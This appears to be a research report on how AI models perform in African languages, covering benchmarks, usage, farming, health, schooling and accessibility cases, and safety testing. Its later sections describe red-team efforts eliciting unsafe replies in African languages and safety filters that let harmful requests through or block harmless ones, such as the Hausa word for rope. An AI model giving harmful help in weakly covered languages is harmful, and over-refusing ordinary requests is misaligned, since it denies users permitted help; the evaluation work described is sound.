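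Changing only the instructions had a clearer effect. When the questions stayed in English and the instructions were in Yoruba, Hausa or Igbo, GPT-4o lost 9 to 11 points, while Gemini lost at most 1.5. The instructions required each model to give a probability for every option in a strict format, so GPT-4o may have had trouble following them. An app for Nigerian schools could have the same problem if its developers wrote the hidden instructions in Yoruba and pupils uploaded English homework.

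### What newer models have changed

Proprietary models have improved a great deal since those tests, at least with text. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists its current Claude models' scores on Global-MMLU, a translated test of general knowledge, as percentages of each model's English score.

| Model | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.3% | 96.3% |
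| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94.0% | 87.0% |

An older edition of *Multilingual support* listed 89.5% for Swahili and 78.9% for Yoruba as the best results of any Claude model. It used a different translation of the test, which may explain some of the improvement since then, but probably not most of it. Companies began reporting these gaps only recently. Anthropic's safety and capability report for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was its first to compare accuracy in English with accuracy in low-resource languages.

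The table shows that a gap remains for people who use the cheaper models. Haiku, the smallest, scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English, and this understates the loss because guessing alone would score 25%. For example, if Haiku scored a hypothetical 85% in English, it would score 74% in Yoruba. Subtracting the 25% from each leaves 60 points in English and 49 in Yoruba, a drop of about 18%.

The results also reflect African life less than they might seem to. The test is translated from English, has no pictures, and includes many questions on subjects such as American law. Anthropic ran every model at its highest reasoning setting, which is slower and more expensive than most everyday use. Global-MMLU also includes Hausa, Igbo, Amharic and several other African languages, but the table covers only Swahili and Yoruba, even though Hausa has more speakers than Yoruba. Neither column shows how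 well the models handle Kikuyu.

The most recent *Afri-MCQA* scores on African photos are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Newer models would surely do better, but it is harder to guess by how much, because the problem was mostly missing facts. A model can learn to read Yoruba more fluently without learning what a Ghanaian washing powder smells like.

### Proprietary and open-weight models

In *Afri-MCQA*, the gap between proprietary and open-weight models was much wider in African languages than in English. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini outscored Gemma 3 27B by 20 points in English and by 33 in native languages. Gemini also answered more than five times as many open-ended native-language questions correctly as Gemma did.

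Text-only tests show the same thing. Azime and colleagues found that every model they compared did better in English than in the average of 14 African languages. *IrokoBench* found that the best open-weight model, Gemma 2 27B, reached 63% of GPT-4o's performance on African languages. UBC NLP, a research group at the University of British Columbia, keeps a ranking based on Sahara, a collection of tests that Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, in *Where Are We?*, compiled from public datasets. Some of its scores, averaged over four groups of tasks:

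| Model | Type | Sahara score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | Proprietary | 55.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Proprietary | 40.6 |
| Command A | Open-weight | 29.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open-weight | 29.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open-weight | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Open-weight | 22.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Open-weight | 17.1 |

Even the top model scores only 18.2 on one of the four groups. The best open-weight model on the list has an overall score just over half that of the top model.

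Part of this gap comes from model size. The largest open-weight model in *Afri-MCQA* had 27 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is almost certainly much bigger, though Google doesn't publish its size. Tonja and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B did no better than the 12B version in native languages, which MBZUAI's account takes to mean that the training data is the problem. On Sahara, however, the 27B Gemma model scored 28.1 and the 4B model scored 17.1.

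Model size can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 70B scored 26.6 on Sahara, less than the smaller Gemma 3 27B, and the even larger Llama 4 Scout and Command A scored only slightly higher than Llama 3.1. Google may well train Gemini, which it sells, on more African-language data than Gemma, but nobody outside the company can check.

Neither the ranking nor *Afri-MCQA* includes an open-weight model from 2026. Newer open-weight models have improved on most other tests, so the gap may now be narrower than these figures show. There is no good evidence on whether it has narrowed for African languages, and almost none for questions about images.

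Anyone can train open-weight models further, an advantage that rankings of finished models don't reflect. Speech was Qwen 2.5-Omni's weakest skill in *Afri-MCQA*, where its transcripts of African languages were close to noise. *AfriVox* (2026) reports that further training on three Nigerian languages cut the model's word error rate by up to 54%, and that it then did better than the previous best systems for those languages. A team in Lagos could do the same for a language Google has overlooked, if it has the recordings.

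## Missed benefits in health, farming, schooling and access

Someone who speaks only Hausa may get worse answers from an AI tool than an English speaker does, or may have no tool she can use at all. Test scores measure only the first problem. The second appears, if anywhere, in figures on who uses AI, and better Hausa support wouldn't always solve it, because she may also lack a smartphone or money for data.

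A bad chatbot can leave people worse off than no chatbot, because someone who gets a fluent but wrong answer may not ask the pharmacist or neighbour they would otherwise have asked.

### Who uses AI in Africa

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide use generative AI. Microsoft calculates the share for each of 147 economies from its own products' usage data, adjusted for the country's devices, internet access and population. The news site iAfrica lists the African figures from the same data.

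| Country | Share of working-age people using AI, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| South Africa | 23.1% |
| Namibia, Botswana | about 15% |
| Egypt | 14.8% |
| Nigeria | 10.1% |
| Kenya | 8.7% |
| Uganda, Tanzania, Ethiopia | below 8% |

The world figure had reached 18.8% by the second quarter, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *Microsoft Report* (2026). It was 28.8% in the richer countries that Microsoft calls the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South.

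Most Tanzanians speak Swahili, which AI models handle better than almost any other African language, yet Tanzania ranks below Nigeria and far below South Africa in the table. This is evidence against language explaining most of the gap.

These estimates are rough. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares Microsoft's estimate of 8.7% with a survey in which 97.5% of online adults in Kenya had used an AI tool in the past month. The survey's exclusion of people who are offline explains only part of the difference, because both numbers could be right only if about 9% of working-age Kenyans were online (8.7 ÷ 97.5), and far more are. The survey probably reached unusually keen internet users, while Microsoft's method may miss people who use AI only on a phone.

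It would almost certainly miss AfriGPT, a chatbot that the phone company Africell runs over text message in Sierra Leone. Its users need no smartphone or internet connection, and it handles more than 6,000 interactions a day, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, whose researchers are studying the chat records. Because plain text messages can't carry photos, users can't send AfriGPT a picture of a leaf or a label and ask about it.

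Figures by language are scarcer and older. Daepp and Slaughter (*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, 2026) analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They found African languages "effectively missing from usage entirely". In Africa and Asia, the share of users who mostly wrote in English was larger than the estimated share of the population who can speak it.

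That could mean that people fell back on English because the chatbot worked poorly in their own language, or that the first Africans to use Copilot regularly had attended English-speaking schools. The researchers' language detector, GlotLID, may also have missed some chats in Hausa or Zulu. They also point out that models have improved since 2024.

### A farmer with a diseased leaf

Farming has the best field evidence of the four areas, and it comes from FarmerChat, a free advice app. Its developer, the non-profit Digital Green, counted over a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil by February 2026. Farmers usually report a sick crop by sending a photo without text.

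In *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis*, Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026) traced about 1.16 million of these photos through the app. OpenAI's GPT-4o first checks whether a photo is usable. Plantix, an outside diagnosis service, then names the crop and the problem, and the app writes the advice. The last two columns are shares of all the photos from each country.

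| Country | Photos | Rejected by the quality check | Crop named | Disease or pest named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 452,995 | 20.2% | 66% | 19% |
| Kenya | 237,241 | 18.3% | 60% | 23% |
| Nigeria | 71,035 | 18.0% | 66% | 19% |
| India | 389,597 | 45.0% | 30% | 18% |

In the three African countries together, Plantix did not even name a crop for 36% of photos. It judged the plants in most of the other photos healthy.

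Language has almost nothing to do with these failures. The quality check most often rejects photos because something other than the plant fills the frame, or because the picture is too coarse or out of focus. Nobody has measured how many of the rejected photos were usable. Plantix recognises 81 crops and gives no diagnosis for any other. India does much worse than any of the African countries, even though its major languages have far more data than Africa's.

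For farming, the missing data is pictures of crops, so more Amharic captions for photos of dogs and bicycles wouldn't help. Ganesh and colleagues trained a small specialised model on farmers' own photos, and it named the crop correctly 95.4% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the existing system. The answers used for scoring came from a panel of AI models, not agronomists, so both figures could be off.

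Language affects whether farmers can understand the advice they receive. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) surveyed 450 Kenyan users by phone, chosen at random from a database that Digital Green supplied. Ninety percent reported no problems, and seven in ten had applied the app's advice in the past month. Among those who found all the information easy to understand, 71% were using the service in ways that changed their farming, compared with 51% of the rest.

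However, 51% of these farmers had been to a university or polytechnic, and only 13% had stopped at primary school or never attended. Nearly three-quarters were men. 60 Decibels concludes that the app isn't reaching the farmers with the lowest literacy. Its phone survey covered only users, so it can't show what kept other farmers away, which could have been the language, the phone, the cost of data or not knowing about the app. When asked which features were most useful, 80% named typed search and only 19% named voice, as one would expect from a well-schooled group.

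The users' complaints fit both explanations. One woman sent a picture of a diseased avocado and learned that avocados weren't in the app. Another said trainers had promised the app would be free to use, but she couldn't open it without buying a data bundle.

A few farmers do get a service in a language that otherwise had none. The African Technology Policy Studies Network describes Ataa Christiana, a cashew farmer in Brodi, Ghana, who couldn't read the language on her pesticide labels and now gets diagnoses and advice from an app in Twi. This is a single account from an organisation that promotes this kind of work.

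Research outside AI provides firmer evidence that language affects whether farming advice gets through. Reeves and colleagues (2024) compared 37 online campaigns in Kenya that used animated videos to teach farming methods. The English-language campaigns ranked 28th and 36th, while many in local languages did well.

No published trial has yet shown that FarmerChat raises harvests. A randomised trial in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments in advance, will measure yields and household income over two seasons. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a second, smaller pilot in Kenya that runs until January 2027.

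### A patient with a medicine label

Suppose a woman in rural Tanzania buys tablets with English instructions on the box and photographs it so that a model can explain them in Swahili. Current models read clear English print easily, so the lack of Swahili image-text pairs doesn't affect this step. But the model may make mistakes when it explains the instructions in Swahili. This loss is inferred from how models perform in tests, and no field figures support it.

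Swahili speakers count the hours from sunrise, so *saa mbili* ("hour two") is eight o'clock and *saa nane* ("hour eight") is two o'clock. If a medicine label says to take a tablet at 8 and a model writes *saa nane*, the sentence looks correct and the patient takes the tablet six hours late. The best models have been trained on enough Swahili to avoid this mistake, but a small model could easily make it. Languages such as Bemba have much less text from which any model could learn such conventions.

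The patient also can't check the answer, because she can't read the label. A rough translation of a recipe is still useful, but for a dose she might be safer getting no translation and going back to the pharmacy.

In Ghana, phone companies and health platforms already offer chatbots that ask about symptoms but don't use photos. The chatbots then recommend whether to seek care. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) warns that no clinician has to review the recommendation, and that patients may not know an AI system made it. If a chatbot misinterpreted a symptom described in Twi, the patient would have no easy way to find out.

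Senegal has health chatbots in Wolof. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) describes SaytuTension, which gives information about high blood pressure, and Saytù Hemophilie, a French-Wolof chatbot about haemophilia. SaytuTension seems to rely on replies that people wrote in advance. This is a sensible design for a language with little data, because fixed replies in good Wolof avoid the errors that generated ones can contain, but the chatbot can't explain a label that its writers didn't anticipate.

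In allAfrica's *AI Chatbots Can Boost Public Health in Africa*, researchers who reviewed health chatbots across the continent found that most worked only in a few languages, mainly English and French. Only one chatbot in operation had a measurable effect on public health. It ran on Facebook Messenger and served people in Kenya and Nigeria who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. So most patients who use only an African language have lost little so far, because English speakers nearby haven't gained much either, but the loss will grow if the English tools start to work.

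The clearest sign that people want this kind of help comes from Rwanda. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, offered 832 rural recipients a ChatGPT-based chatbot on WhatsApp. Its report *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility* describes what they asked between November 2025 and April 2026. One message, translated from Kinyarwanda, was "Why does my child cough at night?" Many people wrote late in the evening, long after clinics had closed.

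That is about 25 messages for each person offered the chatbot, or roughly one a week, even though GiveDirectly calls the models' Kinyarwanda "inconsistent and often poor". Voice messages were slow and unreliable, and answers were less useful the further people lived from Kigali, the capital. The charity hasn't yet measured whether the chatbot made anyone better off.

### A pupil with an exam diagram

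Africans probably use chatbots most for schoolwork. Daepp and Slaughter found that schoolwork was the main use for most regular Copilot users in two-thirds of countries, and that its share tended to be larger in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.64 with income). They suggest that students may be the first people to adopt AI in poorer countries, or that people who use AI for work had moved to paid chatbots.

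Most African secondary schools teach in English, French or Portuguese, so a pupil who photographs a diagram of the heart will usually find it labelled in the language she is taught in. If she asks an AI model about it in that language, she gets nearly as good an answer as a pupil in London. An explanation in Yoruba, which she might understand better, would be somewhat worse because the words for "ventricle" and "valve" are rare in Yoruba text and the model may invent them.

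Younger children are at a greater disadvantage. Ethiopia teaches its early grades in local languages, and the labels on diagrams in Amharic textbooks are in a script that *Centurio*'s models struggled to learn to read. Existing African-language image datasets offer little help because they consist mostly of photos and storybook drawings. Publishers and education ministries own the labelled textbook diagrams.

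These claims are arguments without direct evidence. The closest evidence is the test on Nigerian exam papers, in which models that are now outdated did worse than students. It measured whether the models could answer the questions, but not whether pupils learned from the answers.

Research on real chatbot conversations also tends to miss these children. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyses chats from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but all the participants do paid online work and are comfortable with computers, and two-thirds are men.

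### A blind user who needs pictures described

Apps such as Be My Eyes send a blind person's photo to a vision-language model and read the description aloud. For this to work in Hausa, the model must recognise what is in the photo and describe it in Hausa, and the user's phone must have a Hausa voice to read the description out.

In the other three cases, the model can rely partly on English text or specialised training. Here, the user needs a caption, which is what an image-text dataset trains a model to write, so the shortage of African-language pairs affects this user more directly than the farmer or the patient.

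A blind user also has the least protection against mistakes, because she cannot check a description against the photo. When machine translation turned "kayaks" into the Hausa word for "sea", a sighted person could have seen the boats, but a blind user would have pictured open water. A blind person told that a plate of amala is chocolate pudding might eat something she had meant to avoid.

Some of the harm does not involve AI. When a Yoruba news site leaves out alt text, the hidden image descriptions that screen readers read aloud, its blind readers hear no description of the images and dataset builders have no captions to collect. Adding alt text would help both groups.

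This claim, like those about the label and the diagram, is inferred from how the tools work. Measuring how much worse the service is in practice would take a trial with blind users in, say, Kano and London.

### Does use rise when a language is supported?

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) made the most careful attempt to separate the effect of language on AI use from that of poverty. They labelled a country low-resource if its dominant language has little text online. On average, 9.9% of working-age people in those countries used AI in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

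Low-resource countries are also poorer, so the team used a regression that gave more weight to the countries most like them in income, electricity, internet access and age. The remaining difference was 2.1 percentage points, slightly less than a fifth of the original 11.4-point gap. This means about 12.1% of people in the low-resource countries would use AI if language were no obstacle, instead of 10.0%, an increase of about a fifth.

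The estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 38%, and two of the three alternative methods give intervals that just include zero. After weighting, the comparison group was equivalent to only about 21 countries. Misra and colleagues also classified DR Congo, Cameroon and Angola as high-resource because they treated French or Portuguese as the dominant language, though many people there speak neither well. This probably makes the language effect look smaller than it is, because it puts some of the worst-served people in the comparison group. They report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects.

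Their numbers don't support their further claim that building better training datasets is the only solution. A gap in use doesn't show which fix would close it, and experiments with repeated Swahili pairs and translated captions have improved models without any new data from speakers.

Changes over time would be better evidence, and the best examples come from Asia. Microsoft links the rapid growth of AI use in South Korea and Japan partly to models' improved Korean and Japanese. In Japan, accuracy on a standard knowledge test went from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80% with GPT-4o, and the share of people using AI rose by 34% between mid-2025 and early 2026. But new image features arrived in the same period, and Microsoft also credits Japanese government policy. Nearly everyone in both countries is online, so a better model could gain users almost at once. It might not in Malawi, although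 Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* singles out Malawi as a country where use is low even after adjusting for income and internet access.

Daepp and Slaughter compared how often people used a chatbot in each language with how well 15 models scored in that language on a difficult knowledge test. Use was under a hundredth of the English level in languages scoring below about 65%, and rose with the score above that, which suggests a threshold. The five African languages in the test averaged 41%. If the threshold is real, models can improve in a language for years and gain hardly any new users, and then use may grow quickly. But the usage data come from one chatbot in 2024, and the languages above the threshold are mostly those of rich countries, so income could also explain the pattern.

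### The claimed cycle

Campaigners for African languages often describe a cycle. AI tools work poorly in a language such as Ewe, so few people use them in it. Companies then have few Ewe conversations to learn from and see little demand, so the next model is poor in Ewe too. Barker (2026), in *Africa's AI challenge*, quotes academics who fear that leaving languages out "increases the technology divide".

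The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Experiments show that adding data improves a model. The country comparisons suggest that poor tools reduce use, but don't show by how much. The step from little use to little data is the weakest and rests mostly on reasoning. Chat records are only one source of training text, and most of that text comes from the public web, which private conversations never reach.

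A language can also escape the cycle, as Yoruba has. Copilot's 2024 records contained almost no African-language chats, yet by late 2026 Anthropic's best model scored nearly as well in Yoruba as in English. The improvement must have come mainly from sources other than chats, such as web text, translation, data that funders paid for, and what models carry over from better-covered languages. Governments can add to those sources directly. Togo, for example, has asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations in the country's languages.

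The claim is more convincing for the smallest languages. They have little web text and few translators, so conversations with speakers might be one of the few remaining sources of data, and a tool that can't understand the speakers won't get any.

### Is language data the main obstacle?

Most Africans today face other barriers to using AI before language. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) puts internet use in Africa at 36% in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. It also cites an estimate from GSMA, the mobile operators' association, that 60% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa live within range of mobile broadband but don't use it, because of cost, literacy or the lack of a suitable phone. In rural Benin, only 11% of communities have electricity, according to Caribou's *The role and potential of social agriculture*, and even a chatbot that used flawless Fon would not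 reach a village where nobody can charge a phone.

Unlike a lack of electricity, though, illiteracy is a barrier that language data can lower. With good speech recognition in their own language, people who can't read could still use a phone by talking to it, so it makes little sense to say that literacy must come first.

Many people also have a second language that AI handles well, and the strongest paid models lose little performance in the larger African languages. How much this reduces the missed benefits depends on the case.

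Farmers who speak English or Swahili can already use FarmerChat, and an organisation can pay the AI costs for them. The quality check costs just over a cent per photo, so checking all 821,787 photos that the system judged would cost between $8,700 and $10,800. Diagnosis doesn't need a large paid model, since small models trained on farmers' photos did it better. Adding more crops to the system and making mobile data cheaper would probably help more farmers at first than adding more text in Luo. But farmers who speak only Luo still couldn't understand a correct diagnosis, and spoken advice is their main hope.

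Language is a much bigger barrier for patients, because those who most need help with an English label are the ones who don't read English. A good paid model could probably explain the label in Swahili or Hausa. A clinic could pay for one and have a nurse check the answer, which seems safer than leaving the patient alone with it. The open-weight models tested in *Afri-MCQA* mostly failed at open-ended and spoken questions in African languages. A health ministry that wants to keep patients' photos off foreign servers would have to use open-weight models and train them further.

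In secondary school, money is likely to be the bigger barrier. Pupils can usually read the language of the exam but can't pay for a subscription, so they use whatever model is free. These smaller models also lose more performance in Yoruba than larger ones do. In the early grades, where children may know only their home language, language is the bigger barrier, although few children that age have their own phone.

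A blind person who speaks English well can use the same captioning app as a blind person in London. One who speaks only Hausa needs both a Hausa caption and a Hausa voice to read it aloud, and can't fall back on reading the text or looking at the picture. The app may be free, but she still needs a smartphone and a data connection for every photo. An open-weight model running on the phone would remove the data cost, but it would have to be small, and the smallest model in *Afri-MCQA* got almost every open-ended question in an African language wrong.

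## Weaker safety testing and false descriptions of African life

An app that speaks perfect Hausa could still give a blind user in Kano dangerous advice that it would refuse to give in English, or describe the guests at her cousin's wedding as people in costume.

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Many also add a filter, a separate model that screens users' messages and the chatbot's answers. Developers build and test most of these safeguards in English.

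### Which languages come first

In their readiness report, Azime and colleagues ranked 58 African languages to work out which ones researchers should put into safety tests first. They did not test how safely any model behaves. They based the ranking on how much web text each language has, how many people speak it, how well Google's Gemini translates into it, and whether any country where people speak it has a national AI policy. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries had one.

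| Group | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Zulu, Nigerian Pidgin |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Tswana, Twi, Bemba |
| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Kikuyu, Luo, Malagasy, Luganda |
| Foundational support needed | All others | Tigré, Wolaytta |

(The counts include three varieties of Arabic.)

The report's main safety argument is that poor translation can leave dangerous faults in a model unnoticed, because developers often make safety data for a new language by translating English data.

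The order makes practical sense, because a safety test needs qualified reviewers and a model that can hold a conversation in the language. But it delays testing in some languages that people can already use with these models. Kikuyu is in the third group, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher in Kikuyu than in any other African language in *Afri-MCQA*. The policy criterion also seems weak, because a government's AI strategy gives little indication of whether a chatbot will give a Luganda speaker safe advice.

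### Refusals and broken replies

Some of the same researchers later tested models directly in *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which covered ten African languages, seven of them from the "fully ready" group. They used xAI's Grok 3 model to write situations set in particular countries, and three people from each country checked them. Each situation led to two harmless requests and two harmful ones, in English and in the local language. For example, a quarrel over land might lead to a question about how mediation works and a request for help threatening the neighbours.

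OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored the models' replies out of 100 for safe handling and for language quality, and people checked a sample of its judgments. The table shows some of the averages.

| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
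| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 79.6 | 49.0 | 74.8 | 35.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 67.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 65.8 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

The two proprietary models at the top lost 2 and 5 points on safety, while the open-weight models below them lost between 19 and 44. An OpenAI judge may favor an OpenAI model, but that can't explain the open-weight models' losses.

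A model with a low safety score may have given dangerous instructions less often than the score suggests, because many of the replies were incomplete, off topic or barely readable. In *AfriGuard*, Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and warn that a test that only checks whether the model helped would count a garbled reply as a refusal, making the model look safer than it is.

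A model's bad Wolof may protect people by accident. If a developer improves the Wolof without adding safety training, the model could become more dangerous. That isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.6 Luna had the best scores for both language and safety. Broken replies also do harm, because half of the requests were harmless and deserved a proper answer.

### What the filters get wrong

The specialised filters did worse than general chatbots at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Since about half the requests were harmful, random guessing would give an F1 score of about 50. Nearly half of the filters scored 53.1 or less in African languages. Some, including Meta's Llama Guard models, mostly let harmful requests through. Others mostly blocked harmless ones, so users with ordinary questions would get no answer.

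Better filters need not be large. The team trained one with 270 million parameters on its own African-language examples, and it did about as well as models up to 30 times larger. The filter had an advantage, though, because its training examples were produced in much the same way as the test.

Language explains less of the difficulty when models have to identify the kind of harm a request involves. The best models scored only about 59 when sorting requests into ten categories. Sunflower, a Ugandan model, scored almost as low in English (58) as in African languages (55).

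Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested 15 models on a different task, applying written rules to a conversation. The starting questions came from 155 health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other professionals in six African countries. GPT-5 turned each question into a short set of rules for a chatbot. For each set, other models wrote one conversation in which the chatbot followed the rules and one in which it broke them. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores for five of the models.

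| Model | Everything in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Everything in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (filter) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| CultureGuard (filter) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (filter) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (chatbot) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (chatbot) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

If half the conversations break the rules, as the design suggests, a filter that flagged every conversation would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 67, so CultureGuard's score in the last column is no better than that filter's.

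Part of the drop may come from the translations. Before the team removed the worst ones, the Igbo rules averaged 43 out of 100 on an automatic quality score. Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, scored close to zero, so the team dropped it. Native speakers of four languages checked 20 examples each, but no native speakers checked the other languages. A model can't apply a rule that was garbled in translation, which may be why the strongest models did better with English rules. For now, a company that moderates Hausa conversations is probably better off keeping its rules in English.

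Hate speech is one of the five themes in *UbuntuGuard*. Even in English, the models made slightly more mistakes about politics and religion (over 6%) than about education (5.3%). This may be because politics and religion depend more on local knowledge, such as which nickname for an ethnic group is an insult, but a gap of about one point is weak evidence for that.

Filters can also wrongly flag ordinary African words as harmful. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, collected requests that students in Ghana, Nigeria and India had typed into image generators, often mixing English with a local language. Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxicity, marked about 5% of the mixed requests as harmful but not their English translations. In one of the paper's examples, a filter flagged a request for a picture of a man holding *igiya*, the Hausa word for "rope", but accepted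 it once the team translated that word.

### 4,216 tests and no failure rate

The largest collection of safety tests in African languages came from a public competition. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, published in July 2026, reports that 320 people made more than 42,000 attempts to get unsafe behaviour out of AI models. The organisers removed invalid and repeated entries, had several AI models judge the rest, and kept only attempts that reliably made a model fail, which left 4,216 tests by 307 people. Zindi, the data-science platform that hosted it, says the competition targeted models trained or deployed in Africa.

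| Language | Approximate number of tests |
|---|---|
| Swahili | 1,410 |
| Hausa | 910 |
| Yoruba | 590 |
| Igbo | 390 |
| Zulu | 270 |
| Afrikaans | 160 |
| Amharic | 140 |
| Akan | 130 |

Harmful instructions (14.5%) and illegal activity (13.0%) are the largest risk categories. Unsafe medical advice accounts for 7.7%, or about 325 tests, and hate or harassment for 6.1%, or about 257. If the hate tests are spread across languages in the same proportions as the other tests, Akan has about eight, which is too few to tell how well a model handles hate speech in Akan.

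The benchmark does not show how often models fail, because the published material contains no results for any model, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. Dividing 4,216 by 42,000 wouldn't give a failure rate either, because the organisers discarded many attempts as duplicates and the participants were trying to cause failures. Swahili's large share probably reflects who entered, so it does not show that models are least safe in Swahili. Developers can now run the tests on their own models, and publishing the results would provide comparable figures.

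### Do the findings apply to pictures?

*AfriGuard*, *UbuntuGuard* and the GSMA benchmark contain no pictures, but their findings probably apply partly to vision-language models, because these models write their answers with an ordinary language model. If that language model can't write a readable refusal in Wolof, it still won't be able to when the prompt includes a photo.

Some safety protections should carry over to African languages better for pictures than for text. A filter that checks the image itself receives the same violent photo whether the caption is in Hausa or English. It is harder to catch a threat that depends on both image and text, such as a harmless photo of a neighbour's house sent with a threatening Hausa message, because the filter has to interpret the Hausa as well as the photo. Measuring how often filters do this correctly would require a test that pairs photos with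 African-language messages.

Image filters can also block harmless requests. For *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) tried to generate pictures of people from every country doing everyday things such as cooking and jogging. OpenAI's system raised a safety flag whenever the request mentioned South Sudan, so he had to leave the country out, and he later left out Sudan for a similar reason. The same flag would have stopped someone in Juba from getting a picture of a South Sudanese family at breakfast.

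### The Ewe surgeon and the sheep

Students in Cape Coast, Ghana, asked image generators for "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery". The Ewe are a people of Ghana and Togo, but the picture showed a white man operating on a sheep, presumably because "ewe" is also the English word for a female sheep. Another student asked for a picture with a Boneshaker, a kind of truck well known in Ghana, and got a bed. Requests for fufu and banku, two Ghanaian staples made from dough, produced vague, Western-looking food.

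These examples come from the collection by Rastogi and colleagues, which has 6,565 failures from Ghana and 5,152 from Nigeria. Like the GSMA benchmark, it records only failures, so it can't show how common they are. But it does show that the usual lists of harms miss some of what people object to. In a Nigerian workshop, participants reported a picture of a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft. No standard safety filter would check for that, and many Nigerians might not mind the picture.

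Image generators learn from image-text pairs, so their mistakes give some idea of what the pairs contain. The clearest measurements are of food. In 2024, *The World Wide recipe* tested generated pictures of 30 dishes from each of five African countries, as well as American dishes, by asking people from those countries whether the food was right. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew 83% of the American dishes correctly, compared with 54% of the South African, 39% of the Kenyan, 29% of the Algerian, 16% of the Nigerian and 15% of the Cameroonian dishes. Many failures were generic stews with random vegetables, often in rough clay bowls. The newer generators that have replaced DALL-E 3 surely do better, but these figures don't show by how much.

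The same team found that a dataset can itself misdescribe food. Contributors had submitted three Nigerian dishes, *adalu*, *úkwà* and *akìdì*, that all count as kinds of pottage. *WorldCuisines* has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for pottage, which is shared among many countries and illustrated with a Wikipedia photo of potato pottage with truffle. A model could learn everything in that dataset without learning that the three Nigerian dishes are different.

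### Dressed for the wrong occasion

In a newer study of clothing, Alsudais generated 2,060 pictures of people from 206 countries and territories in five everyday activities, half with DALL-E 3 and half with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 28.4% of the pictures, someone wore traditional dress that the prompt had not mentioned. The share was highest for the Middle East and North Africa (70.4%), followed by South Asia (65.0%), and sub-Saharan Africa was also affected more than most regions. Traditional dress can be realistic in activities such as cooking, but 15.9% of the pictures of jogging and football showed people in clothes that were impractical for sport.

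Gemini, the newer model, put people in traditional dress less often than DALL-E 3 (25.7% against 31.1%) but in impractical sports clothes more often (18.2% against 13.6%).

Missing data is only one cause. OpenAI's software rewrote each request before DALL-E 3 received it, and it added the word "traditional" to 88% of requests for the cooking scene. OpenAI could have removed the word without collecting any new photos. The word appeared much less often for other activities, in only 4% of the football requests, yet some of those pictures still showed traditional dress.

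The tools that check generated pictures may reinforce the tendency to show traditional dress. Alsudais had CLIP and two other models score how well each picture matched its request. All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional dress, although the requests did not specify it. When Alsudais removed the country's name from the text, this scoring advantage shrank or reversed, so the name seems to have made traditional dress look like a better match.

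If dataset builders filter web photos with a model such as CLIP, a photo of a Ghanaian family in kente cloth, with "Ghana" in the caption, might be slightly more likely to be kept than one of the same family in T-shirts. This is a guess based on generated pictures, and the difference in CLIP's scores was small (33.5 against 32.8), but a filter applies such a difference to billions of image-text pairs.

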